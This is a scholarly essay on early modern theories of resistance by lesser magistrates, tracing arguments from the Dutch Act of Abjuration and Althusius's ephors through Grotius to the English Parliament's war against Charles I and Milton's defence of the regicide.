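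William Barclay, a Scottish Catholic who taught law in France, attacked the resistance theorists by name in *De regno et regali potestate* (Paris, 1600). The Morgan Library's record of the book lists his targets as Buchanan, "Brutus" and Boucher, and notes that Barclay also denied the pope any authority over kings in worldly matters. He called his opponents "monarchomachs", a word that Kingdon and Mellet (2009), in *Les Traités monarchomaques*, date to this book. The insult was effective because it put a Scottish humanist, a Huguenot and a League preacher in one class. Nicholls, in *Catholic resistance theory*, objects that it hides the religious difference between them, and finds that Barclay struggled to answer Boucher on how the Church and the commonwealth are related. The word also hides their disagreement over tyrannicide, since Buchanan and Boucher let a private person kill a tyrant,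 while Brutus did not let a private person attack a lawful king, even a tyrannical one.

Bodin did not deny that officials may restrain a ruler who shares power with them, but he denied that France had such a ruler. A defender of lesser magistrates can fairly reply that this is a question of fact about the French constitution, and some of the facts supported Brutus. The Parlement of Paris registered the king's decrees and treaties, the king's letters were invalid until the chancellor sealed them, and he could not give away crown lands without the Estates. Bodin could answer that kings had often got round these checks. But under his own theory, a usurper's heirs become lawful kings after a hundred years of undisturbed possession. If long possession can make a king lawful, a long practice of consulting courts and Estates ought to have some legal force too.

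Lawyers had argued long before Bodin about whether magistrates' power was merely delegated. According to an old story, Emperor Henry VI asked two jurists who held the *merum imperium*, the power of the sword on which Bucer had built his case. Lothair said that only the emperor did, and received a horse. Azo said that other magistrates held it too, and most medieval lawyers agreed with him. French jurists of the sixteenth century leaned towards Lothair. Yet Benert found that many of them treated a magistrate's jurisdiction as his own while he held office, and let him obstruct a king who was perverting justice. These jurists stopped well short of letting magistrates restrain the king himself, but they did not make magistrates completely dependent on him, as Bodin did.

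The comparison with guardians gives a further answer that holds even if the king appoints every officer in France. A court may appoint a child's guardian, but the guardian's duty is to the child, and the judge cannot order him to starve the child. Bodin would accept that the guardian must refuse such an order, but would deny that he may bar the door when the judge sends someone else to carry it out. To defend barring the door, Brutus must show that an officer's duty to protect the people also authorizes him to use the means of protecting them. The royalists never gave a good reason why that duty should stop when the danger is greatest.

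Even Barclay allowed some resistance. He held that a whole people could defend itself against unbearable cruelty, as long as it did not attack the king, and he accepted that a king ceases to be king if he sets out to destroy his realm or hands it to a foreign power. The people are then free to act, but someone still has to call them together, and a town council or a high court is a safer choice than an assassin like the friar who killed Henry III.

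## The Dutch Estates and Althusius's ephors, 1581–1625

Unlike the French Estates General, the States General of the Netherlands began to meet in 1576 without the permission of the country's ruler, Philip II of Spain. In 1581 its members declared that he had forfeited his power over them.

Philip ruled the seventeen provinces of the Netherlands separately, as duke of Brabant, count of Holland, count of Flanders and so on, and he had sworn to respect their privileges. Most provinces had their own assembly, called the States, in which nobles and towns, and in some places the clergy, voted taxes and made complaints. These provincial States sent delegates to the States General.

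In 1567 Philip sent the Duke of Alva with an army to punish the provinces for a wave of Protestant riots. Alva executed several leading nobles and tried to impose a ten per cent sales tax. In 1572 most of the towns of Holland and Zeeland rebelled and put themselves under William, prince of Orange, who had fled abroad before Alva arrived. Philip had once made William governor of these provinces, and the States of Holland went on treating William as the king's governor. They kept up the pretence for years. In 1575, while they were fighting Philip's troops, they founded the University of Leiden by a charter in his name.

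Most of the other provinces joined them in 1576, after mutinous Spanish soldiers sacked Antwerp, but the alliance soon split. In 1579 Artois, Hainaut and Walloon Flanders formed the Union of Arras and made peace with Philip. Talks at Cologne between the king and the remaining provinces failed. In 1580 Philip outlawed William and put a price on his head. William answered with a long defence of his conduct, translated by Duke as *Apology of William of Orange* (1998), in which he still called himself governor of Brabant, Holland, Zeeland, Utrecht and Friesland. By then the States General were negotiating with the Duke of Anjou, the French king's Catholic brother, who was to become their new lord. They could hardly swear loyalty to Anjou while Philip was still their lord.

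### The Act of Abjuration

On 26 July 1581, at The Hague, the States General approved the edict now known as the Act of Abjuration. *Texts concerning the Revolt of the Netherlands* (Kossmann and Mellink, 1974) includes the edict in English.

1. God appoints a prince to protect his subjects, as a shepherd protects his sheep. The prince exists for the subjects, "without whom he cannot be a prince", and they do not exist to serve him as slaves.
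2. A prince who takes away their liberty and privileges is a tyrant. His subjects should renounce him and choose another, "notably when this is decided by the States of the country".
3. They have an even better case if they have petitioned him humbly and have no other means left.
4. In the Netherlands the prince governs under an oath, and nearly all the provinces accepted him on conditions. If he breaks them, he forfeits his sovereignty by law.
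5. Philip has broken the conditions and rejected every appeal. He has therefore forfeited the provinces *ipso jure*, by the operation of the law itself.

Most of the Act is a history of Philip's reign, which the States used to prove the last point. They began with his plan for new bishops, each of whom would receive a rich abbey. Abbots had votes in some of the provincial States, so the king's appointees would have gained the leading places in the assemblies meant to restrain him. The privileges barred Alva from governing because he was a foreigner. They also forbade him to take arrested nobles out of Brabant for trial, as he did, and he had no legal authority to judge them. The States then listed their attempts at a peaceful settlement, from the nobles' petition of 1566 to the talks at Cologne. They added that Philip had promised to punish the leaders of the mutiny but had praised and rewarded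 them in letters that were intercepted.

This account was one-sided. The States blamed the disturbances of 1566 on Philip's regent and her supporters and said nothing about the Protestant crowds who had wrecked churches. They also wrote that Philip had put to death both envoys sent to him that year, although one, the marquess of Bergen, died of illness. But many of their charges concerned public acts that a lawyer could check against a charter.

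By using the phrase *ipso jure*, the States avoided claiming that they had deposed Philip. They said they were announcing that he had lost the provinces by his own acts. But if the law alone had removed him, he had stopped being their lord when he first broke his oath, and officials kept using his name and seal for years after that. In practice he lost his office when the States said so. This was close to Beza's rule that only the Estates may judge a king. Yet the word "notably" leaves room for subjects to abandon a tyrant without a decision by the States, and the States praised William and "other good citizens" for doing so in 1572.

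The States also released every officer, judge and vassal from his oath to Philip, rather than relying on Beza's argument that officers serve the realm and not the king. They ordered judges and councillors to swear a new oath against Philip, and either continued their commissions or issued new ones. They collected the king's seals and took his name and arms off the coins. These precautions suggest that many Dutch officials still thought of themselves as the king's men and wanted someone with authority to tell them they no longer were.

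### Huguenot theory and local charters

The opening of the Act resembles Beza and the *Vindiciae*, and the States could have learned the argument directly from Huguenots. Languet and Duplessis-Mornay, the two men most likely to have written the *Vindiciae*, had both spent time in William's circle. But medieval writers had also said that kings exist for their people, and the comparison of a king to a shepherd is much older, so similar wording does not prove that the States borrowed from the Huguenots.

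The Estates' omissions are better evidence. They did not mention Romans 13, the kings of Israel, or a covenant to keep God's worship pure. They complained that Philip had tried to tyrannise over people's consciences, for which people answer to God alone, but they claimed no duty to suppress false religion. So of the two agreements in the *Vindiciae*, they used only the one between king and people. This suited provinces that still had many Catholics and were about to take a Catholic lord, and it meant the Estates did not have to show that their own religion was the true one.

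Most of the charges against Philip came from local charters. The most useful charter was the Joyous Entry of Brabant, which dukes had sworn to observe since 1356. If a duke broke it, his subjects could refuse him service and obedience until he put matters right. This justifies a good deal of what Brabant did after 1576, but it is only a right to suspend the duke. It does not let his subjects remove him permanently or offer the duchy to a French prince. The States also wrote that "nearly all" the provinces had accepted Philip on conditions, which conceded that some had not.

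The charters therefore show that Philip had broken the law, but the States needed a more general theory to justify replacing him in every province. They based it on the principle that a prince exists for his subjects and on a natural right to defend one's liberty and family. It is unclear from the text alone whether they took this from Huguenot books or from the older tradition behind those books.

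UMass Dartmouth's *The Act of Abjuration* (2016) describes the Act as the most explicit statement, before the American declaration of 1776, of a people's right to throw off a tyrant and form their own government. That is probably true among official documents, though Buchanan had gone further in a book two years earlier. But the States, not the people at large, made the decision in 1581, and they did not speak for the whole country. UMass Dartmouth also notes that the provinces of the Union of Arras took no part. The States of Hainaut, which were as much lesser magistrates as the States of Holland, had gone back to the king.

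Anjou tried and failed to seize Antwerp by force in 1583, then left the country. He died in 1584, and that July a Catholic, Balthasar Gérard, shot William dead. The States then tried an English governor, the Earl of Leicester, who quarrelled with them and went home in 1587. After that they stopped looking for a lord and governed by themselves. Spain agreed to a truce in 1609 and recognised their independence in 1648.

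### Althusius's ephors

The German lawyer Johannes Althusius thought every well-ordered state needed a body like the States General. He was a Calvinist and was teaching at Herborn when he published his *Politica* in 1603. The next year he became syndic, or chief legal officer, of Emden, a port on the Dutch border. The city was in a long quarrel with its lord, the count of East Frisia, and relied on Dutch help. Althusius published enlarged editions in 1610 and 1614. The chapter on tyranny was not in the 1603 edition, so readers first saw it after he had gone to work for a city in conflict with its ruler.

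Althusius built the state up from smaller groups. Families and guilds form towns, towns and districts form provinces, and provinces and cities agree to form a commonwealth. Sovereignty belongs to the whole commonwealth, which cannot give it away and can only appoint people to administer it. These administrators are a supreme magistrate and a number of ephors.

Althusius described the ephors in chapter 18, *The Ephors and Their Duties*. They hold office by the consent of the entire people, who may vote individually or by district, or draw lots. The people may also let the king fill a vacancy, or let an ephor pass his place to his heirs. This definition was broad enough to cover unelected German princes. He wanted ephors to be rich and powerful, because such men have the most to lose if the commonwealth does badly.

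The ephors' duties are to choose the supreme magistrate, to keep him within the limits of his office, to govern when the throne is vacant or the ruler is unfit, to remove him if he becomes a tyrant, and to defend him and his rights against plots and overly powerful nobles. Earlier resistance writers had said little about this last duty. Althusius thought it answered the complaint that ephors weaken a king. He compared them to doctors, who do a man no harm by keeping him from the food that makes him ill. The king in turn must keep the ephors from abusing their power.

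The ephors decide by majority vote, and no general decree of the king is valid without their approval. Together they rank above him because they act for the people, but individually they rank below him. Like Brutus, Althusius distinguished those who watch over the whole realm from those who look after one part of it. In the Empire, the seven electors were general ephors, while dukes, counts and imperial cities were special ephors, each with a territory to protect.

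### The contract with the ruler

In chapters 19 and 20, *The Constituting of the Supreme Magistrate*, Althusius explained the ruler's position through the Roman contract of mandate, by which one person undertakes to manage another's affairs. The ruler first promises to govern according to God's law, the laws of the realm and the conditions of his election. The people then promise to obey him if he does so. They keep any power they have not expressly granted. Ponet, who had also called the king an agent, thought the people could revoke the appointment when they pleased. Althusius held that neither side could withdraw from the agreement while the other kept it.

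As an example, Althusius copied out the twenty-five articles that Charles V swore at his election. Charles promised to bring no foreign troops into Germany without consent, to give public offices to Germans, to summon no member of the Empire to a court outside its borders, and to use no force against anyone willing to submit to the law. The Dutch had made much the same demands of Charles's son, Philip II.

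A royalist could object that most kings had signed no such list. Althusius replied that if a people accept a ruler without stating conditions, the law should presume they meant him to rule justly. Even if they gave him all their power in the widest terms, he argued, nobody should read the grant as permission to destroy them, because no people would have agreed to that. He added that nobody can renounce the right to defend himself against violence.

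The agreement also binds the people, sometimes to their disadvantage. If they have promised the crown to one family, they must accept the eldest son even if he is deaf, mute, or of a different religion. This rule would have given the French throne to Henry of Navarre while he was still a Protestant.

### How to convict a tyrant

Chapter 38, *Tyranny and Its Remedies*, sets out how the ephors should proceed against a tyrant, a ruler who stubbornly destroys the foundations of the commonwealth. Althusius gave the example of Philip II, who had imposed a new government on the Netherlands by force, against its basic laws. A ruler who has bad habits or fails in some part of his office is not a tyrant, just as most misdeeds by a husband do not end a marriage.

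1. They call a general assembly of all the orders of the people, which examines the ruler's acts and judges whether they amount to tyranny.
2. They warn him repeatedly. His tyranny is firmly established only if he ignores them and can do whatever he likes without punishment.
3. They try every remedy short of deposition and make sure that the cure will not be worse than the disease.
4. They resist him. If he attacks the law only in words, they answer in words. If he uses force, they may raise an army from the inhabitants and their allies.
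5. If he proves incurable, they remove him and appoint someone else. They may kill him only if they cannot protect themselves in any other way.

The public finding in the first step improved on earlier accounts. The Magdeburg pastors had left each official to judge the ruler by his own conscience, and Beza had asked only that the tyranny be notorious, which his opponents could always deny. A vote of all the Estates gives officials and subjects something definite to follow. Althusius let the ephors summon the assembly themselves, since a king might try to stop it from meeting, and he counted interference with the Estates as a form of tyranny.

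Althusius also made an exception that lets the ephors resist at once when delay is dangerous and the evil is growing. He needed this rule because a town cannot wait for a national assembly while soldiers are attacking it. But people who want to fight a king nearly always think that delay is dangerous. The best way to limit the exception is to apply it only to defence, so that nobody may remove the king before the assembly has judged him.

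The Dutch followed most of this procedure, in a different order. They had warned Philip for fifteen years, and their States set out the charges and gave a judgment. But Holland had already been fighting for nine years when they gave it, and the southern provinces were absent from the assembly.

### One ephor, or none

Althusius allows a single ephor to do much less than the ephors acting together. Without the others' agreement, he may not depose the king, declare him a private person, kill him, or fight him outside his own territory. He may only refuse to submit to the tyranny and defend the people in his care. He must fight for the whole realm only against a usurper. Brutus had compared the king to a drunken captain whom one sober officer could tie up, and Althusius evidently thought it too dangerous to give one officer that power.

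Althusius's Dutch example does not fit these rules. He praised Holland, Zeeland and their allies for defending the other provinces against Spain while discussing usurpers, but Philip was a lawful ruler. If Philip was a tyrant by practice, as Althusius says elsewhere in the chapter, the rules required Holland, acting by itself, to stay within its borders.

Althusius allowed secession, which restored much of the power he had denied to the single ephor. One part of a realm may leave the rest, choose another ruler or a new form of government, and defend that choice by arms. It may do this if its whole welfare plainly requires it, if the king stubbornly breaks the basic laws, or if true worship demands it. Beza had allowed a governor only to defend his town, but Althusius let a province that could not depose the king of the whole country end his rule over itself.

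Althusius kept Beza's rule that private persons may fight only under an official and must otherwise flee, and he counted those who refused to help a resisting ephor as deserters. But he allowed a private man to defend himself, though not to raise a rebellion, when the ruler's agents openly attacked his life.

Althusius held that in a country without ephors, the people must do the ephors' work, voting by district or individually, and should appoint temporary defenders against a tyrant. He called ephors traitors if they sided with the tyrant and insisted that they cannot sign away rights that belong to the people, but he did not say who may then enforce those rights.

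Like Brutus, Althusius compared the people to a ward who can act only through a guardian, which left a gap in his account of the ephors. Barclay had already used the comparison against the resistance writers, arguing that a king has more power than his people because a guardian has more power than his ward. Althusius answered that a ward is weaker only because he is too young to judge, and that an owner who appoints a manager stands above him. This is a good answer about kings. But if the people are like an adult owner, they should be able to dismiss their ephors as well, and if they are like a child, they could not have appointed anyone.

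Emden was not an ephor by Althusius's own rule, because he wrote that a city subject to the Empire only through a count or prince is not one of the Empire's estates. To defend Emden's resistance, he had to apply the theory a level down, with the city and its neighbours restraining the count as the electors restrain the emperor. He cited jurists who held that an intermediate ruler can lose a jurisdiction he abuses. Few Germans were willing to follow him. Benert found that most of those who revived the Huguenot theory for the Empire could not apply popular sovereignty inside the princes' own territories, and he connects this with the growth of princely autocracy there.

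### Reinking's limited obedience

Dietrich Reinking, a young Lutheran jurist at Giessen, rejected the idea that rulers get their power from the people. In his 1619 treatise on secular and church government, he argued that the emperor receives his authority from God and the princes receive theirs from the emperor. In his view, even an unjust ruler holds a divine office, as Pilate did when he judged Christ. Ordinary subjects must obey him even when he serves only his own interests. They should refuse a command that breaks God's law or the law of nature, but they may resist only with prayers and tears.

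Reinking nevertheless reached nearly the same conclusion as Althusius about the great men of the Empire, and quoted him in support. He argued that the emperor stands above ordinary civil law but not above the Empire's fundamental laws or his own agreements, since everyone has to keep promises. If the emperor overturns the foundations of the state, those who share in public government may first restrict his freedom of action and finally remove him. Another Lutheran, Henning Arnisaeus, had objected that children cannot repudiate a bad father. Reinking answered that the fatherland comes before the father, and that Roman law even let a son kill a father who betrayed his country.

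So a writer could defend lesser magistrates without appealing to popular sovereignty. But Reinking faced the same problem as the Saxon jurists of 1530. A broken promise may explain why the emperor loses his protection, but not why princes whose authority comes from him may use it against him. Reinking could only answer that God had given the princes the sword too.

### Grotius's objection

Hugo de Groot, usually known as Grotius, pressed this point. He had been the legal officer of Rotterdam until 1618, when the States General arrested him during a conflict with the province of Holland. He escaped from prison in a book chest and settled in Paris, where in 1625 he published *De iure belli ac pacis* ("On the law of war and peace"). Book 1, chapter 4, section 6 deals with lesser magistrates.

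1. By nature everyone may resist an injury, but a state may forbid this for the sake of public peace. Otherwise it would be a crowd and not a state. Private persons therefore may not resist the sovereign.
2. All of a magistrate's power to govern is subject to the sovereign. Whatever he does against the sovereign's will lacks that power and counts as a private act.
3. A magistrate is therefore a public person towards those below him and a private person towards those above him. Grotius compared him to a middle term in logic. "Bird" is a general class when we think of sparrows, but only one kind of thing when we think of animals.
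4. So lesser magistrates may not resist the sovereign either.

Grotius supported this from Scripture, citing Peter's description of governors as men sent by the ruler and holding that Paul's command to submit in Romans 13 binds magistrates too. He added that many brave and pious officials served under the wicked kings of Israel, yet none opposed them by force without a special command from God. He answered the story of Trajan's sword by arguing that Trajan wished to appear as a leader under the judgment of the senate and people, so an officer who turned the sword on him would have been carrying out their sentence.

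In a note added in 1642 he named his opponents, among them Pareus and "Junius Brutus", but not Althusius. The comparison with logic would not have impressed Althusius, who had told another critic that an analogy illustrates but proves nothing. The argument depends on its second step. If a magistrate's power comes wholly from the king, as that of a French governor arguably did, the conclusion is hard to avoid. Althusius denied that this was true of ephors. He held that the people gave them their power before there was a king, and that they use it to appoint him. On this view, electors who meet to judge an emperor are using power that did not come from him.

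Grotius had prepared for this reply in the previous chapter, *The Division of War Into Public and Private*, where he attacked the view that sovereignty always lies with the people. He argued that because a man may make himself a slave, a people may hand itself over completely to a king. Althusius thought such a surrender impossible, but Grotius partly agreed with him in section 7, which asks whether the founders of a state would have wanted everyone to die rather than ever resist a superior's violence. Grotius doubted it, unless resistance would throw the state into turmoil or kill many innocent people, and he would hardly dare condemn a group that defended itself in extreme danger. Althusius interpreted a people's grant of power by the same method. But Grotius allowed this right to threatened people whether or not they held office, and even then they must not harm the king himself.

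Grotius also listed exceptions to the ban on resistance. Subjects may resist a king who is answerable to the people, like the kings of Sparta, or one who shares sovereignty with a senate and seizes its part. They may also resist if the terms of a king's accession release them from obedience when he does some specified thing, or reserve a right to resist him. His examples of such a reserved right included Brabant and Flanders. A king also loses his throne if he sets out to destroy a whole people. Grotius thought a sane king with only one people would hardly do this, but a king with several might ruin one to please another and plant colonies there. The States had accused Philip of something very similar in 1581, when they said his Spanish advisers wanted to rule the Netherlands like the Indies.

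These exceptions cover much of what Althusius wanted for the Empire and the Netherlands, but the two men still disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Althusius held that every people keeps the right to restrain its ruler, so nobody could have given a king absolute power. Grotius thought the people may have given everything away, so an official who resists has to produce the clause that allows it, which Beza's governor would have had great difficulty doing.

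Grotius's objection is strongest against an ephor who acts alone. Althusius ranked each ephor below the king and said that the majority of them acts for the people. If a count closes his borders against a king whom most of the other ephors still support, his authority cannot come from the king or the assembly. Only the people of his own province could have given it to him, and if they can authorise a war against the king, they are already close to being a separate state. Holland was in this position in 1572. In a book of 1610, Grotius had defended its revolt by arguing that the States of Holland had been sovereign all along, not that lesser magistrates may fight their sovereign.

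## The English Parliament against Charles I, 1642–1649

Grotius allowed resistance where a king shares sovereignty with another body, and in 1642 the two Houses of the English Parliament claimed to share it with Charles I. The immediate quarrel was over control of the militia, each county's part-time soldiers. Catholics in Ireland had rebelled in October 1641. England needed an army to suppress the rebellion, but many members of Parliament feared that Charles would use the army against Parliament first. In January 1642 he brought armed men to the House of Commons to arrest five members, who had already fled. He left London a few days later.

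In March the Houses passed the Militia Ordinance, which named new commanders for the counties and empowered them to muster and train men. Charles refused his consent, so the Ordinance never became an Act. In April he rode to Hull, which held a large store of arms. Sir John Hotham, whom Parliament had made governor, shut the gates on him, and Charles proclaimed Hotham a traitor.

### The king's office against his person

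The Houses defended themselves in a declaration of 26 May, and again after Charles forbade his subjects to obey the Ordinance. Their argument was roughly as follows.

1. The king does justice and protects his people through his courts and ministers. A judge must follow the law even if the king personally tells him not to, and the judgment is still the king's.
2. Parliament is the highest of these courts, and also the council responsible for the kingdom's safety.
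3. Its orders for the kingdom's defence therefore carry royal authority, whatever Charles himself may say.
4. Using force against the king's personal commands, in order to uphold his laws, is not making war on the king. The people who fight for Charles against the laws are the ones making war on him.

Condé ran into difficulty in 1562 when the French king declared himself free. The Houses avoided this problem because they did not claim to know what Charles privately wanted, but their argument meant that nothing he said could count against them.

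English lawyers distrusted the distinction between the king's office and his person. Barons had used it against Edward II in 1308, and Sir Edward Coke condemned it in his report of a famous case three hundred years later. The distinction was also hard to maintain in battle. The royalist clergyman Henry Ferne pointed out that the Houses could hardly promise not to hurt Charles while they fired cannon at his army, since artillery "puts no difference betwixt King and common souldiers".

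Henry Parker, a lawyer, gave the Houses a more general theory in his *Observations upon Some of His Majesties Late Answers and Expresses*, published that July. He argued that power begins in the people, who entrust it to a king on conditions. He concluded, as the *Vindiciae* had, that the king is greater than any one subject but less than all of them together. Parker compared a king who attacks his people to a general who turns his cannon on his own soldiers and so frees them from obedience while the attack lasts.

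The Huguenots had treated officials as guardians who act for the people and may betray them. Parker thought Parliament was, in effect, the people, and so could have no interest in oppressing them. He accepted that every state must have an arbitrary power and thought Parliament could safely hold it. His argument gave the Houses far more than the lesser magistrate's right to defend the people in his care.

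### Ferne: a share in lawmaking is a right to refuse

Ferne's *The Resolving of Conscience* appeared that autumn, and Charles Herle, a Presbyterian minister, published his *Fuller Answer* on 29 December. The Commons summoned Ferne to answer for his pamphlet, but he fled to the king at Oxford. Malcolm (1999) reprints both pamphlets in *The Struggle for Sovereignty*.

Ferne accepted limits on the king's power. He said that subjects should disobey unlawful commands and could refuse the king money. If the king himself attacked a man, the man could ward off the blows and hold the king's hands, but he could not hit back. Ferne denied only that anyone, including officials, could take up arms.

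Ferne had a good biblical case that the ban on resistance applied to officials too. The 250 leaders who rose against Moses held public positions, and God still destroyed them. The Roman Senate had governed an empire not long before Paul wrote, so it had a better claim to restrain Nero than Parliament had to restrain Charles, yet Paul told everyone to submit. He also found it remarkable that the prophets, who so often denounced wicked kings, never told the elders of Israel to resist them.

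Ferne argued that the king, the Lords and the Commons could each refuse a proposed law but none could make one alone, which protected each from the other two. The king needed this protection as much as the Houses did, he said, and his right to refuse a bill would be worthless if they could take his army for using it. Ferne also noted that Charles had become king before swearing his coronation oath, and that no clause in the oath allowed anyone to resist him for breaking it. He added that Pareus's son had excused his father's remarks on resistance by saying they applied to elected rulers and not to the kings of England.

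Ferne then asked who was to judge whether the king had betrayed his trust. If Parliament was to judge, he asked why a hundred members of the Commons should see more clearly than the three hundred who had left or disagreed. He also warned that the people might one day use the same argument against Parliament and say that "The Members of the two houses do not discharge the trust committed to them". Ferne concluded that some person or body in any state must have the final say, and that it was safer to give it to the king.

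### Herle: the Houses judge

Herle answered that Ferne had misidentified the "higher powers" of Romans 13. In England the highest power consists of three partners, the king and the two Houses, so the Houses are not resisting a superior when they oppose Charles. Herle compared them to a son who holds land in trust jointly with his father. The son must obey his father at home, but he has an equal say in managing the land. If one partner neglects the trust, the others must make up for his failure. The Militia Ordinance did this temporarily, pending the king's agreement to a proper law.

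Herle settled the question of who judges by eliminating the other candidates.

1. The written law cannot decide what its own words mean.
2. The judges may be wrong. They had upheld Ship Money, a tax that Charles raised without Parliament's consent, and Parliament overruled them.
3. The king and the Houses make laws together, but they cannot settle a dispute between themselves by a joint decision.
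4. The king admits that he is no lawyer, and he gains by enlarging his own power and income.
5. The Houses remain. Their members are numerous and must live under the laws they interpret, and "interests are better state security than oaths".

The last step is weaker than it looks. Members of Parliament shared their constituents' interest in low taxes and secure property, but they also had an interest in keeping power. Charles had agreed in 1641 that this Parliament could not be dissolved without its own consent, so voters had no regular way to remove its members. And if the Houses may decide what the law means in every dispute with the king, they can decide that he has no right to refuse them anything, which makes him their subordinate rather than one of Herle's three partners.

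Herle thought the Houses could err, but he called their judgment "to us inevitable". He held that the people had kept no power to use against Parliament, because they act through it. If the king and Parliament together ordered everyone to deny Christ and worship the sun, he argued, Christians would have to suffer rather than resist. "'Tis not the cause, 'tis the constitution", he wrote, that permits resistance. For the Magdeburg pastors, the cause had mattered most.

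Malcolm describes Herle as following Calvin in reserving resistance to magistrates and courts. Malcolm is right that Herle denied it to private persons, but Herle also made the Houses part of the supreme power. Grotius's objection therefore did not apply, because in Herle's account the Houses had no superior. His argument gave no support, though, to a sheriff or town council that had to act without Parliament.

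### Hunton: nobody judges

Philip Hunton, a Wiltshire minister who supported Parliament, thought both men had destroyed the mixed monarchy they claimed to defend. Liberty Fund's *Tracts on Liberty by the Levellers and their Critics Vol. 8 Addendum* dates his *A Treatise of Monarchy* to 24 May 1643. In it, Hunton agreed with Herle that the king and the Houses each held their share of power directly from the constitution. He thought they had to, because it would be unnatural "that a derivative power should turn back and set bounds to its own beginning", a point Grotius could also have made.

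Hunton did not accept Parker's claim that those who make a king must remain greater than the king. He replied that a man who gives away his land does not afterwards own more of it than the recipient. In his view, whether the people kept any power over their ruler depended on what they had agreed to. He thought that under a limited monarchy people could resist the men who carried out a king's destructive orders, but could not attack the king himself.

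Hunton then considered who could judge a limited king accused of breaking his limits. A foreign judge would end the country's independence. If the king judged his own case, he would have no limits, and if the community judged him, he would be its officer and no longer a monarch. Hunton concluded that there could be no legal judge. Malcolm quotes Hunton's remark that to ask which part of the government makes the final decision "is to demand which of them shall be absolute".

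Hunton thought people should tolerate minor abuses. If an abuse threatened the constitution itself, they should expose it and petition against it, and resist if petitions failed. Each person then had to decide which side was right. Hunton regarded Parliament's votes as valuable evidence, because its members were well placed to see the danger, but he did not think a vote obliged anyone to agree. In such a crisis, he wrote, people are "unbound, and in state as if they had no government".

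This concession was awkward because the doctrine had been meant, since the 1530s, to keep such decisions away from private persons. The royalist Sir Robert Filmer replied in 1648 that if every man's conscience is the judge, the result is anarchy. Hunton's last phrase is open to this criticism, because if there is no government, the Houses have no more right than anyone else to raise an army.

But Hunton was mostly admitting what the other writers already assumed. Ferne told his readers not to trust Parliament blindly and asked them to work out for themselves which side had armed first. Even Herle said that a soldier who fought for Parliament against his own conscience sinned. The earlier writers had the same difficulty. Beza's merchant had to decide whether his governor was defending the town or rebelling, and the citizens of Magdeburg whether their pastors were right about the Interim.

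Deciding whom to follow is different from deciding to start a war. When two authorities give opposite orders, private people cannot avoid the first decision, because obeying either authority is a choice. The doctrine can still forbid them to start a war. A Kentish farmer in 1643 had to judge between Charles and the Houses, but he did not have to raise a regiment of his own. The doctrine holds in this narrower form if Hunton's "unbound" means only that no human court can make the farmer's choice for him, but not if it means that all public authority has ended.

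### Rutherford on inferior judges

Herle's theory protected Parliament, but Samuel Rutherford defended magistrates of every rank. The Scottish church sent him to London in 1643 as a commissioner to the Westminster Assembly, which was planning the reform of the English church. His *Lex, Rex* ("The Law, the King") came out in 1644. Its main target was John Maxwell, a Scottish bishop who defended the divine right of kings. *Samuel Rutherford on Law and Covenant* (De Freitas, 2003) connects *Lex, Rex* with the covenant theories of Heinrich Bullinger, Philippe Duplessis-Mornay and Althusius.

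Royalists said that judges were the king's deputies and could have no power against him. Rutherford argued that judges are God's deputies as truly as the king is.

1. King Jehoshaphat appointed judges in Judah and told them that they judged for God and not for man. A king's deputy would have judged for the king.
2. A judge answers to God for his own sentences. If the king orders him to condemn an innocent man, he must refuse, and the order will not excuse him if he obeys.
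3. The king may choose who becomes a judge, but this does not make him the source of the judge's power.
4. A king has a wider jurisdiction than a town judge, but both do the same kind of work under the same God.

Ferne had unintentionally given the third step good support. He insisted that even when the people choose a king, his power comes from God and not from them. By the same reasoning, a judge's power does not come from the king who appoints him.

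Rutherford also partly answered Ferne's point about the prophets. Isaiah and Jeremiah rebuked judges for failing to rescue the oppressed, and they made no exception for cases where the king was the oppressor. But a judge's duty to do justice in his court does not by itself entitle him to raise troops. Rutherford's second step shows that a judge may not pass the unjust sentence the king wants, but the king can then send soldiers to act without a sentence. To justify fighting them, Rutherford relied on the judge's duty to use the sword for the innocent, and on self-defence. He held that a man under attack should first plead and then flee, and may fight only if neither will save him. A whole nation, with its children and its sick, cannot flee, so it may fight sooner.

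Rutherford also differed from Herle about Parliament, arguing that its members hold their power in trust, and that if they betray that trust, the people who sent them may resist them, cancel their acts and take back their commissions. He thus specified who could remove negligent guardians, which Calvin and Althusius had not done, and gave Parliament's critics an argument they would soon need.

### The purge and the trial

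By the summer of 1646 Parliament had won the war, with Scottish help. It then quarrelled with its army over pay, religion and the terms to offer the king. Charles, now a prisoner, made a secret treaty with a party of Scots, and a second war followed in 1648. By its end, many officers were convinced that he had to answer for the bloodshed. Most of the Commons still wanted an agreement, and on 5 December they voted by 129 to 83 to pursue one on the basis of his latest offers.

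The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride stood outside the House with soldiers and a list of names. Over several days the army arrested about 45 members and turned away many more. The remaining members proposed putting the king on trial, but the few peers still sitting in the House of Lords rejected the proposal. On 4 January 1649 the Commons declared that all just power comes from the people, and that whatever the Commons enacted was law even without the consent of the king or Lords. It then set up a court of 135 commissioners, many of whom stayed away.

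Charles refused to plead. He asked the commissioners by what lawful authority they had brought him there, and said the Commons had never been a court of justice. Fifty-nine of the commissioners signed his death warrant, and he was beheaded on 30 January. In March the Commons abolished the office of king, though Parliament had begun the war in the king's name.

### Milton and the Presbyterians

Presbyterian ministers in London protested to the army before the king's execution. They said they had supported the war because the Houses had authority to wage it, but that soldiers had only the authority Parliament gave them and were acting as private men when they used force against it. The ministers also appealed to the Solemn League and Covenant of 1643, in which Parliament and its Scottish allies had sworn to preserve the king's person and authority. According to Malcolm, Herle disapproved of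 the execution, and the new government later arrested him on suspicion of helping royalists.

John Milton answered in *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates*, published about two weeks after Charles's death. He argued that all men are born free and that rulers hold power on trust from the people, who may take it back when they choose. But much of the book attacks the Presbyterians as inconsistent. For years they had denied Charles his revenues, his army and his subjects' obedience, and had shot at him in battle. Milton thought they had already deposed him in all but name and were now horrified that others had put him to death.

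Milton also quoted the Presbyterians' own authorities, and added many more in a second edition. They included Luther, Calvin, Bucer, Pareus, Knox and Goodman. The quotations show that respected Protestants thought subjects could resist kings, and that some thought kings could be punished, but they are much less useful on who may do it. Pareus gave the power to those who appoint rulers, such as parliaments and electors. Calvin's remark about spitting on rulers' heads concerned only disobedience. Of the six, only Knox and Goodman clearly gave the people themselves a duty to punish a ruler. Milton himself summed up the reformers' view as allowing an inferior magistrate, but not a private man, to do justice on a tyrant, which was also the Presbyterians' position.

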